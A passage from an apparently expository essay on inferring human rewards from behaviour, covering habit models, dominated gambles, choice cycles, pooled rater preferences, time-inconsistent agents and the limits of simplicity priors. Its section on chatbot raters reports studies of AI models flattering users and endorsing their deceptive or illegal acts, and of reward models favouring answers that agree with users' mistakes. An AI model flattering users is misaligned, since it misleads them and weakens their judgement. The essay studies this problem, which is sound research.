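Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. The person in effect draws a policy once and sticks to it. Good policies are more likely to be drawn than bad ones, but a person who has drawn a bad one keeps making the same mistakes, so seeing one mistake helps to predict later ones.

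A simplified version of the cake example shows how this could affect reward learning. Suppose the man takes cake either 70% or 30% of the time, and the better habit is worth 1 more in total. At β = 1, he has a 27% chance of having the worse habit. The learner again compares two candidates, one in which cake is better and one in which fruit is. After 50 desserts, he almost certainly has the cake habit, but the habit counts as only one piece of evidence about what he likes. The odds that he prefers cake are 2.7 to 1, compared with 23 million to 1 when every dessert counted separately. A larger difference in value between the habits would raise the limit on these odds, but more desserts would not.

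This kind of learner is much less overconfident, but it still leans towards concluding that cake is the better choice, because it assumes that good habits are more common than bad ones. That assumption is the ranking condition applied to habits instead of individual actions.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested prediction in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, using data from pairs of people playing in three kitchens. Each model had to predict a player's next action from what the player had done so far in a game of under three minutes. Neither the Boltzmann model nor a model of optimal play did better than random guessing in any kitchen. The Boltzmann policy distribution was not trained on human data beforehand, but it did nearly as well as a program trained to copy recordings of other people's play. When a player kept making the same poor move in the same position,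 the policy distribution learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting one the player never made.

This comparison used the whole-course Boltzmann model, which can favour a worse first step when many similar plans follow it. A Boltzmann model based on ordinary action values might have done better than chance. The policy distribution also has a built-in assumption, because Laidlaw and Dragan gave more weight from the outset to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same position. Past actions helped prediction more with this weighting.

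They then trained artificial partners to cooperate with each kind of modelled player. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but they were tested with a program imitating people rather than with real people. Giving these partners a memory of what their teammate had done made little difference. Memory would be expected to help if the benefit came from adapting to individual habits, but Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are hard to train.

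The main limitation for preference learning is that everyone in the game had the same known goal, delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known has no hope of recovering an unknown reward. They expect their more accurate model to recover rewards better, but they left testing this to future work. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic model is a reason for caution, because it predicted people better but led to worse inferences. The policy distribution also assumes that people are close to optimal, so it too would give low probability to a habit that greatly reduces a person's reward.

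### Cold water and dominated gambles

All of this would matter little if real people rarely favoured the worse option. An experiment shows that they do favour it only if more than half the participants choose an option that is worse by a standard they accept.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which 32 male students each completed two cold-water trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one and more. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the two to repeat, and 22 of them (69%) chose the long one.

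The order of the trials and the choice of hand made no difference. The students also turned a dial to show their discomfort from moment to moment, and the readings after 60 seconds were almost the same in both trials. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell noticeably at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

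Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to how people remember an experience. They judge it mostly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer that the extra 30 seconds of pain had a reward of about 0.8 for these students.

The long trial may have been the better choice if the students valued a gentle ending. Kahneman and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and most wrongly recalled the long trial as causing less discomfort overall. The researchers also argue that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have taken it, though nobody tested this. Each student made only one real choice, so the 69% is the share of students who chose the long trial, not how often any one student errs.

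Choices between gambles allow a cleaner test, because one gamble can be better than another whatever a person thinks of risk. Consider these two:

- Gamble I pays $96 with a probability of 90%, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%.
- Gamble J pays $96 with a probability of 85%, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%.

Many people find J more attractive. You can see why it is worse by picturing each gamble as a box of 20 tickets and lining the tickets up.

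| Number of tickets | Gamble I pays | Gamble J pays |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | $96 | $96 |
| 1 | $96 | $90 |
| 1 | $14 | $12 |
| 1 | $12 | $12 |

Gamble I pays at least as much as J on every line and more on two of them, so it *stochastically dominates* J. Birnbaum's *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory* (2004) reports that he and Navarrete gave this choice to 100 undergraduates in the 1990s, and about 70% chose J. He thinks people react to the list of prizes as written. J's list has two large prizes and one small one, while I's has one large and two small.

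Random choice can't explain the 70% violation rate, because it can lower the better option's share only to a half. The gambles' average payoffs differ by only 40 cents, so even a fairly careful Boltzmann chooser might split almost evenly between them. Earlier experiments had also found violations, but Birnbaum notes that none had found a rate significantly above 50%, so a sceptic could attribute those violations to confused participants choosing at random.

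Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, ran the test on a larger scale, with prizes in pounds. In their first experiment, 68% of participants chose the worse gamble in one pair and 71% did in a similar pair.

Their second experiment separated lasting preferences from slips by asking people to make the same choice twice. Of 402 people, 219 chose the worse gamble both times, 88 chose the better one both times, and 95 switched. If the choices had been independent, with the same odds for everyone, only about 177 people would have chosen the worse gamble twice and 46 the better one. The figures fit a model in which 72% of people really prefer the worse gamble and everyone slips about 14% of the time. The Boltzmann model was built to handle slips, but the 72% make a consistent error, like the cake-eater's.

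Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also asked 395 people which gamble was more likely to pay better. Of the 305 who at first preferred the worse gamble, 294 thought it was more likely to pay better, so nearly all of them were choosing sensibly given their beliefs. A learner could still infer that they like money if it modelled this false belief, but if it assumed they understood the gambles, it would have to explain why they wanted less money.

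Training hardly helped. An animation showed people how to line up the tickets, and they had to switch between the two views at least six times, but about 60% still preferred the worse gamble afterwards.

### Flattering and persuasive answers

The same question arises for the raters whose comparisons train chatbots. The most obvious suspect is flattery.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. They still rated the flattering responses as higher in quality and trusted the model more, as Cheng (2025) reported in an earlier version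 of the paper.

This is almost a ranking failure, but the experiments measured whether people were willing to apologise, and some participants may not have wanted to. Showing a ranking failure would take evidence that participants later wished they had received the blunter advice.

False claims are a clearer case, since few people want to be told that an error is true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested publicly available reward models, which developers fit to comparisons, on questions containing a user's mistaken belief. The study generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. On some questions, the answers that agreed with the mistake earned the higher average reward. How often this happened depended on the subject and on how the user applied pressure, and it was slightly more common when the user asked "Are you sure?"

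People can also prefer a wrong answer because it looks right. Earlier research summarised in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that raters judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) took dense text and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots with web search, and users tended to prefer answers with more citations even when the citations didn't support the claims beside them.

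Raters can't penalize errors they don't notice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one mistake. Two users picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the contrast with the comics expert suggests that the ranking condition may hold for a rater on one topic and fail on another.

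Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the flattering answer only about half the time, while AI models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time, so replacing human raters with AI ones could make an uninformative comparison misleading. In *SciArena* (2025), people rating answers about scientific literature preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

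*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), probably the most careful recent analysis, examined three large collections of human comparisons and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure to flatter in these data is concentrated in particular topics and kinds of user.

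A bias limited to some questions is harder to find, because raters could comfortably satisfy the ranking condition on average while failing it on, say, questions about their own quarrels. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal the problem either. Two raters who each prefer the worse answer 70% of the time agree with each other 58% of the time, the same rate as two who each prefer the better answer 70% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, in which case they would agree even more.

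### Was it really a mistake?

Filan's defence of eating cake applies more widely. Many apparent errors may be sensible choices by people who know or want something that the observer has left out.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical disease for which treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose the right treatment. If the records leave out blood pressure, patients who look identical in the data receive B 75% of the time and A 25% of the time. A learner would infer that B is better and that doctors make mistakes in a quarter of cases. A machine that acted on this conclusion would give the wrong treatment to every patient with low blood pressure.

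Benac and colleagues try to measure how much information would have to be missing from the records for the doctors' choices to have been right. Their method first fits one reward to all patients, using only what the records contain. It then freezes that reward and looks for the smallest adjustment for each patient that makes the doctors' actions look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that something important is missing from the records.

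The adjustments worked as intended in simulations where the researchers deliberately hid information from the learner. In one task, travellers went left or right at a fork for a reason the learner couldn't see. An ordinary learner predicted 68% of their actions at the fork, while the adjusted learner predicted nearly all of them. The adjustments were about twice as large when the travellers had two independent hidden reasons instead of one. In a cancer simulator, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

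The real data came from intensive care doctors treating low blood pressure. With all the measurements, the ordinary learner matched 63% of the doctors' actions and the adjusted one matched 89%. When the learner was given only the time, the adjustments had to be more than twice as large. Adding a few measurements that had little to do with the decision barely changed their size.

Any method that can adjust the reward for each patient separately will fit better, and with large enough adjustments it could reproduce every action, good or bad. The rise from 63% to 89% therefore isn't evidence that the doctors were right. Benac and colleagues openly assume that the experts are nearly optimal, but someone who trusts the records more than the doctors can read the same numbers as a measure of how often doctors err. The method also doesn't recover the missing information, so it can't show what the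 doctors saw.

Unrecorded goals raise the same difficulty. Suppose the man who eats cake also chooses between the stairs and the lift, and takes the stairs 90% of the time. The stairs are better for his health than the lift by as much as fruit is better than cake. A learner that explains his choices only by health must fit both with a single value, so it predicts that he will make the healthy choice 60% of the time in each case. If the learner adds a separate liking for cake, it can fit both choices perfectly, with health worth 2.20 and cake worth 3.04. But with enough added variables, it can explain any mistake as a correct choice. Shah warned against letting machines explain mistakes away like this in his reply to Filan about the seatbelt.

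We can't tell from the man's record whether he has a real passion for cake or a habit he would like to break. Sometimes we can find out with an experiment that changes something that shouldn't matter to a person with a hidden goal. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues showed a separate group the same two gambles with the tickets already lined up, as in the table above. The prizes and probabilities were identical, so anyone with a hidden reason to want the worse gamble would still have had that reason, but only 18% of this group chose that gamble.

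## Inconsistent choices: when there is no single ranking to recover

When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues changed the layout of their gambles, people changed their answers. It was clear which answer to trust, because one gamble was at least as good as the other on every ticket. Most choices have no such standard. If a diner favours soup over curry on one menu and curry over soup on another, a machine can't tell which answer to discard, and there may be no single ranking for it to find.

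People call at least four different things "inconsistent", and a single ranking survives only some of them.

| Kind of inconsistency | Example | Does one ranking survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The diner takes soup over curry at 73% of lunches | Yes |
| A cycle | Soup usually beats curry, curry beats salad, and salad beats soup | No |
| Dependence on the menu or the wording | A new dish makes him switch from soup to curry | Only if the shift is too small to change the order |
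| Disagreement in pooled data | Most diners like soup best, the rest like curry best | One for each diner, but perhaps none for the group |

Random variation is harmless because the ranking condition requires only that the better dish wins more often.

### Cycles

Suppose the canteen offers the diner two dishes at a time, and he takes soup over curry, curry over salad, and salad over soup, each two thirds of the time. The ranking condition would then require soup to be better than curry, curry better than salad, and salad better than soup, and no numerical values for the dishes can satisfy all three.

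A Boltzmann learner fits rewards to this record anyway. If each pair is equally common and β is 1, the best-fitting rewards make every dish's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)))} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

For each dish, the right-hand side is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. The left-hand side matches this for all three dishes only when their rewards are equal, which makes it 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The learner therefore rates the dishes as equally good and predicts an even split for every pair. It would infer the same rewards for a diner who doesn't care what he eats.

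*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same two-to-one cycle to introduce a general test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal a difference in reward, and the differences around any loop of three options must add up to zero. Here each of the three log-odds is ln 2, so they add up to about 2.08 instead of zero.

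The tie also depends on how often the learner sees each comparison. If the canteen offers soup against curry twice as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting rewards become 0.13 for soup, 0 for salad and −0.13 for curry. Soup now ranks first, although the diner still prefers salad to soup two thirds of the time.

### Do people choose in cycles?

The best-known evidence that people's choices can form cycles comes from Tversky (1969), *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In a later replication, they ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. The chance of winning differed by only 1/24 between neighbouring gambles. Someone might ignore so small a difference and take the bigger prize each time, but notice the 4/24 difference between the two end gambles and take the better chance, so that their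 choices form a cycle.

Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight whose first answers showed this pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. He concluded that five of the eight violated *weak stochastic transitivity*, the rule that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least half the time.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) disputes both the statistics and the interpretation. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown that Tversky's significance test was invalid, and their corrected test found only one of the five violations significant. Regenwetter and colleagues add that even a real violation needn't mean that anyone has cyclical preferences.

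In their example, a student meets his adviser every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and each time offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so she has a consistent ranking on any given day, but a different one on each of the three days.

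If someone follows some ranking at every moment, however often it changes, their choices must satisfy the *triangle inequality* for any three options:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } c) - P(a \text{ over } c) \le 1$$

For the adviser, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. Two-to-one is therefore the strongest cycle that changing rankings can produce when all three preferences are equally strong. A second adviser in the same story chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Her choices look more consistent, but no mixture of rankings could explain them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above 1.

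Only one of Tversky's eight students significantly violated the triangle inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 records, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly. In simulations, their test detected about 77% of randomly generated violations, so it probably didn't miss many large ones.

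The dispute is still open. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several later studies failed to find Tversky's pattern. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues reanalysed his data and four replications, using models in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. For 41 of the 90 participants they could analyse, the data strongly favoured a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity over an unrestricted model. For 27, the favoured model also violated the triangle inequalities. These shares overstate how common cycles are, because two of the studies had already screened out 26 people who seemed unlikely to show them, and all the studies used gambles designed to produce them.

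The defence of the adviser shows that she is rational, but this is of limited help for reward learning. A Boltzmann learner without data on where she teaches would still infer that she likes all three places equally. With that data, it could predict every choice she makes. Observing more meetings would not make up for the missing variable, because they would only repeat the cycle.

### Menus that change the favourite

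In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the *attraction effect*. They asked students to choose between two options in categories such as beers, cars and restaurants, each option better in a different respect. They then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one option (the target) but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, yet the target's share rose by about nine percentage points on average.

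The red and blue bus example showed that a new option can take its share unevenly from the old ones. The attraction effect is stranger, because the new option increases an old one's share. That can't happen in any model where the diner gives each dish a value that doesn't depend on the menu, even a random one, and picks the dish with the highest value. In such a model, an extra dish can only take choices away from the others.

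The ranking condition sometimes holds despite the effect. Suppose the diner chooses soup over curry 70% of the time. The canteen then adds a smaller portion of the same curry at the same price, and his choices become 60% soup, 39% curry and 1% small curry. He chooses soup most often from both menus, though a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer that soup's reward exceeds curry's by 0.85 from the first menu and by 0.43 from the second. If he had started at 55% soup, the same shift would put curry ahead by 54% to 45%, and no single reward could satisfy the ranking condition on both menus.

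Replications have had mixed results. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when they described options with numbers, such as a price and a quality score, but seldom when people saw pictures or tried the products. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce it, 11 of which gave a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect should appear only when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference. The evidence supports a real effect under narrow conditions, which long chatbot answers probably don't often meet. Showing raters only two answers at a time also removes the decoy.

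In the related *compromise effect*, people choose an option more often when it falls between two others. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Tversky, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the list also included an expensive camera, 57% chose the mid-priced one and 22% the cheap one. Some of them may have reasoned that the middle of a shop's range is a safe choice, in which case they learned something about the cameras from the longer list.

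### One reward for many people

Chatbot developers usually fit a single reward to comparisons from many people. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer answer A, which they value at 1, to answer B, which they value at 0.9. The other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a learner with β = 1 rates it higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. But the mean values are

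$$A: \; 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6 \qquad\quad B: \; 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.94$$

Every rater satisfies the ranking condition perfectly, yet the pooled data violate it if "better" means having the higher mean value. (Taking the mean assumes that one unit of value is worth the same to everyone, which choices alone can't establish.)

Some randomness in the raters' choices would have helped the learner. If all the raters are Boltzmann choosers with β = 10, those who slightly prefer A still pick B 27% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, so the learner correctly ranks B first. A wins more than half of comparisons only when β is above about 16.

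Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is invisible to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that with hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by average win rate, the same measure that ranked the descriptions of Paris. Voting theorists call this the *Borda count*. The result follows from the equation that matched predicted wins to actual wins. An answer with a higher learned reward is predicted to win more often against every rival, so it must also have won more often overall.

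The Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by mean value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. In the example the variation differs, because people's values for A range from 0 to 1 and those for B only from 0.9 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, even though a few users badly need the information.

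They also prove that if people choose without error, no algorithm can always recover the order of the mean values, even from unlimited comparisons. If the strengths of preference in the example were reversed, so that 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, and 40% valued B at 1 and A at 0.9, A would still win 60% of comparisons, but it would now have the higher mean, 0.96 against 0.4 for B.

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a spread of possible values for each answer instead of one number. They trained models on a dataset in which half the comparisons favoured the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, with no labels to show which were which. On *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. One version of the new method, which scored each answer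 near the bottom of its estimated spread, did so in 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

Without this pessimistic scoring, the same version preferred the harmful answer in 32% of cases, so the benefit came from being cautious about disputed answers. Caution is a sensible response to possible harm, but it doesn't reveal the mean value. In the example with A and B, the method would have the same 60–40 record, which doesn't show which group cared more.

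### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss. They define *distortion* as the best achievable mean value divided by the mean value that a training method achieves, in the worst case. In the example, choosing A instead of B gives a ratio of 0.94/0.6, or about 1.6. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1, that everyone is a Boltzmann chooser with the same β, and that each person makes one comparison. No method can then guarantee a distortion lower than

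$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This rises from 1.08 at β = 1 to 5.0 at β = 10. We can learn less about how strongly people prefer an option when they choose it more reliably.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons carry no information. In a version set in a canteen with many dishes and β = 10, about 4.8% of diners value one special dish at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special dish at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Choices between any two dishes then split exactly evenly. When one of the two is the special dish, the few diners with strong preferences balance the many with weak ones, and otherwise every diner is indifferent. The special dish has a mean value of 0.048 and each of the others 0.0095, but an observer of these choices can only guess which dish is special.

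For large β, standard training has a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice this limit. Developers also usually keep the trained chatbot close to its original behaviour, and under that restriction the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. *Nash learning*, which looks for a chatbot that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons, achieves the limit with or without this restriction. All these figures describe worst cases, and the distortion for a real group of raters may be much lower.

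A chatbot can avoid some of the loss by giving different people different answers. With information about which raters preferred A and which preferred B, it could give everyone an answer they value at 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for overlapping groups, such as students and people who write in French. The method learns from one comparison per person and achieves the same limit within every group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the chatbot is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But developers have to name the groups before training, so the method can't help people who share a preference but weren't identified as a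 group.

Dong and colleagues ask when a single reward can represent pooled data. An exact representation requires the log-odds to add up to zero around every loop, and a mixture of people usually fails this test even if each of them is a perfect Boltzmann chooser. Dong and colleagues also find a tradeoff in how much detail a reward model gets about the answers. A model that can't distinguish two answers must score them equally, which loses information, but distinguishing more answers introduces more cycles that no score can fit. On three real datasets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the best fit, though a better fit doesn't make the score a mean value.

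### Preferences that change over time

One person's choices can create the same problem as a group's. Suppose the diner takes curry over salad at 90 of 100 lunches, then gives up meat and takes salad at 45 of the next 50. Ramachandran and Amir's method assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same, so it would count 95 curries out of 150 and still rank curry first. Salad would need another 50 lunches at the new rate to draw level. Giving recent choices more weight would correct the ranking sooner, but the estimate would rest on fewer lunches and be noisier.

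Some changes in preference are predictable, such as those caused by hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for the near future and gentle for the far future. A person who divides a reward by one plus the delay in days prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these count as $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

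Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for inconsistent choices. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she gives in and eats there. She is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

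The learner considers many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how they discount the future and how randomly they choose. It updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. After watching one person eat doughnuts twice and reach the café once, by the long route, it put a 59% probability on the person preferring the café. A learner that ignored time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

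Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of their judgments favoured the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This result is compatible with an even split, so it is only weak evidence that people make the same inference as the learner. It also measures what onlookers think, not what the walker wants. The learner treats the undiscounted values as the real preference, so it gives priority to what the walker wanted when planning the trip over what the walker wanted outside the doughnut shop.

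More data may not solve this problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of people who discount non-exponentially generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them. Evans and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by considering only a few possible rewards, one immediate and one delayed for each restaurant.

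### Noise, or preferences made while choosing?

These cases involve a disagreement about what a preference is. On one view, people have stable preferences, and inconsistency is noise around them. Most reward learning takes this view, which works well for slips. On the other, people partly construct their preferences while answering, so how a question is asked helps determine the answer.

The classic evidence that people construct their preferences is a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a modest prize and another with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Random slips in both directions don't easily explain this regular reversal. But *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* showed that if the noise only has to average zero, a stable preference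 is compatible with any combination of choices and prices, which makes it impossible to refute. If we also assume that people favour the bet they truly prefer more than half the time in both tasks, a regular reversal does count against a single ranking.

Other shifts that look like construction are explained more simply by changes in belief. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed raters' preferences by first influencing what the raters believed about a machine's abilities. In their illustration, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and someone who doubts it may prefer the detour, though both want to arrive safely. Given their beliefs, a learner could fit both answers with one reward.

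Both views are probably right about some choices. Few people have to construct a preference for $96 over $90, but a rater comparing two unfamiliar poems may have no preference until somebody asks. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask the same question in several ways. If the diner favours soup over curry whether he chooses from two dishes, chooses from five or says what he would pay for each, he has a ranking that a machine can learn. If his preference changes with the format, more answers in one format only make the machine more confident of the answer that format produces.

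## Can the human model be learned instead of assumed?

A machine could work out what a person wants from their behaviour if it knew what systematic mistakes they make. But nobody has a full list of these mistakes, and a wrong guess can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because the work takes longer than expected. A machine that wrongly assumed the student was short-sighted might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student could write it again.

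A method could try to learn the human model from data along with the reward, and some methods do part of this. Kallus's method learns the link function but assumes that it is increasing. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution learns a person's habits but assumes that good habits are more common than bad ones. Without some assumption of this kind, no method can infer a reward from behaviour.

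### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from the premise that behaviour has two hidden causes. One is the reward, and the other is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. (A planner is a human model that picks one definite action in each situation instead of giving probabilities.) The observer has to find a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ that together produce the person's policy π:

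$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so observing more behaviour can't help.

They then prove that every reward fits every policy. For any $R$, the observer can choose a planner that ignores reward and always returns π. Bayesian updating doesn't avoid the problem, because the likelihood of a reward depends on how probable each planner is:

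$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The observer has to supply $P(p)$, and the person's behaviour can't.

A machine that knows nothing about the planner can't guarantee a small loss either. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever such a machine does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the maximum possible. Suppose two dishes could each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to a diner. Always serving the same dish could leave him 2 worse off than the better dish would, while choosing by coin toss could leave him 1 worse off on average. No other way of choosing guarantees a smaller average loss.

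### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also face many explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, *Occam's razor*, isn't enough to find the right reward. They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, $(p^*, R^*)$. A program that contains this pair can also produce π, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code can then wrap π in a planner that ignores reward, and pair it with a reward of zero for everything. If those extra lines have length $c$, then

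$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p^*, R^*) + c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns π. This absurd pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. The same trick produces a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which goes with a planner that simply takes the highest immediate reward. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't get rid of such pairs.

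We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its negative. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then $-p$ with reward $-R$ produces exactly the same behaviour as $p$ with reward $R$. If $p$ is a perfect maximiser, $-p$ is a perfect minimiser, and turning the program for one planner-reward pair into the program for the other means replacing "max" with "min" and changing the sign of every reward, which barely changes the program's length.

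The cake-eater's record has several such explanations. He takes cake 70% of the time, although fruit is better by 1 by his own judgment.

| Explanation | How he chooses | Reward | Does this rule always make the better dessert likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation (the truth) | Gives later health 38.4% of its proper weight | Fruit better by 1 | no |
| Pure habit | Takes cake 70% of the time whatever the rewards are | Nothing matters to him | no |
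| Pure desire | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Cake better by 0.85 | yes |
| Perversity | Boltzmann, β = −1 | Fruit better by 0.85 | no |

All four predict the 70%. Perversity also identifies the better dessert, but only by luck. Applied to his lunches, the same rule would imply that he dislikes the soup he takes most often.

### What the ranking condition rules out

The ranking condition is the assumption that excludes the minimiser. If a planner makes better actions more probable for every reward, its negative makes them less probable and so fails the condition. The condition also excludes pure habit, because a rule that ignores reward can't favour better actions.

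Behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, reward can depend on the situation as well as the action, so for any behaviour, some reward makes it consistent with the ranking condition. The diner's cyclical choices among soup, curry and salad ruled out a single ranking only because each dish had to keep the same value on every menu.

The minimal model therefore includes a substantive claim about people, that they choose what is better by their own standards more often than what is worse. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share some of them, since we routinely judge what others want and often agree. The minimal model's assumption is plausible for most everyday choices, but for the cake-eater it excludes the true explanation, as well as habit and perversity, and leaves only pure desire.

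### Is the sensible explanation really more complex?

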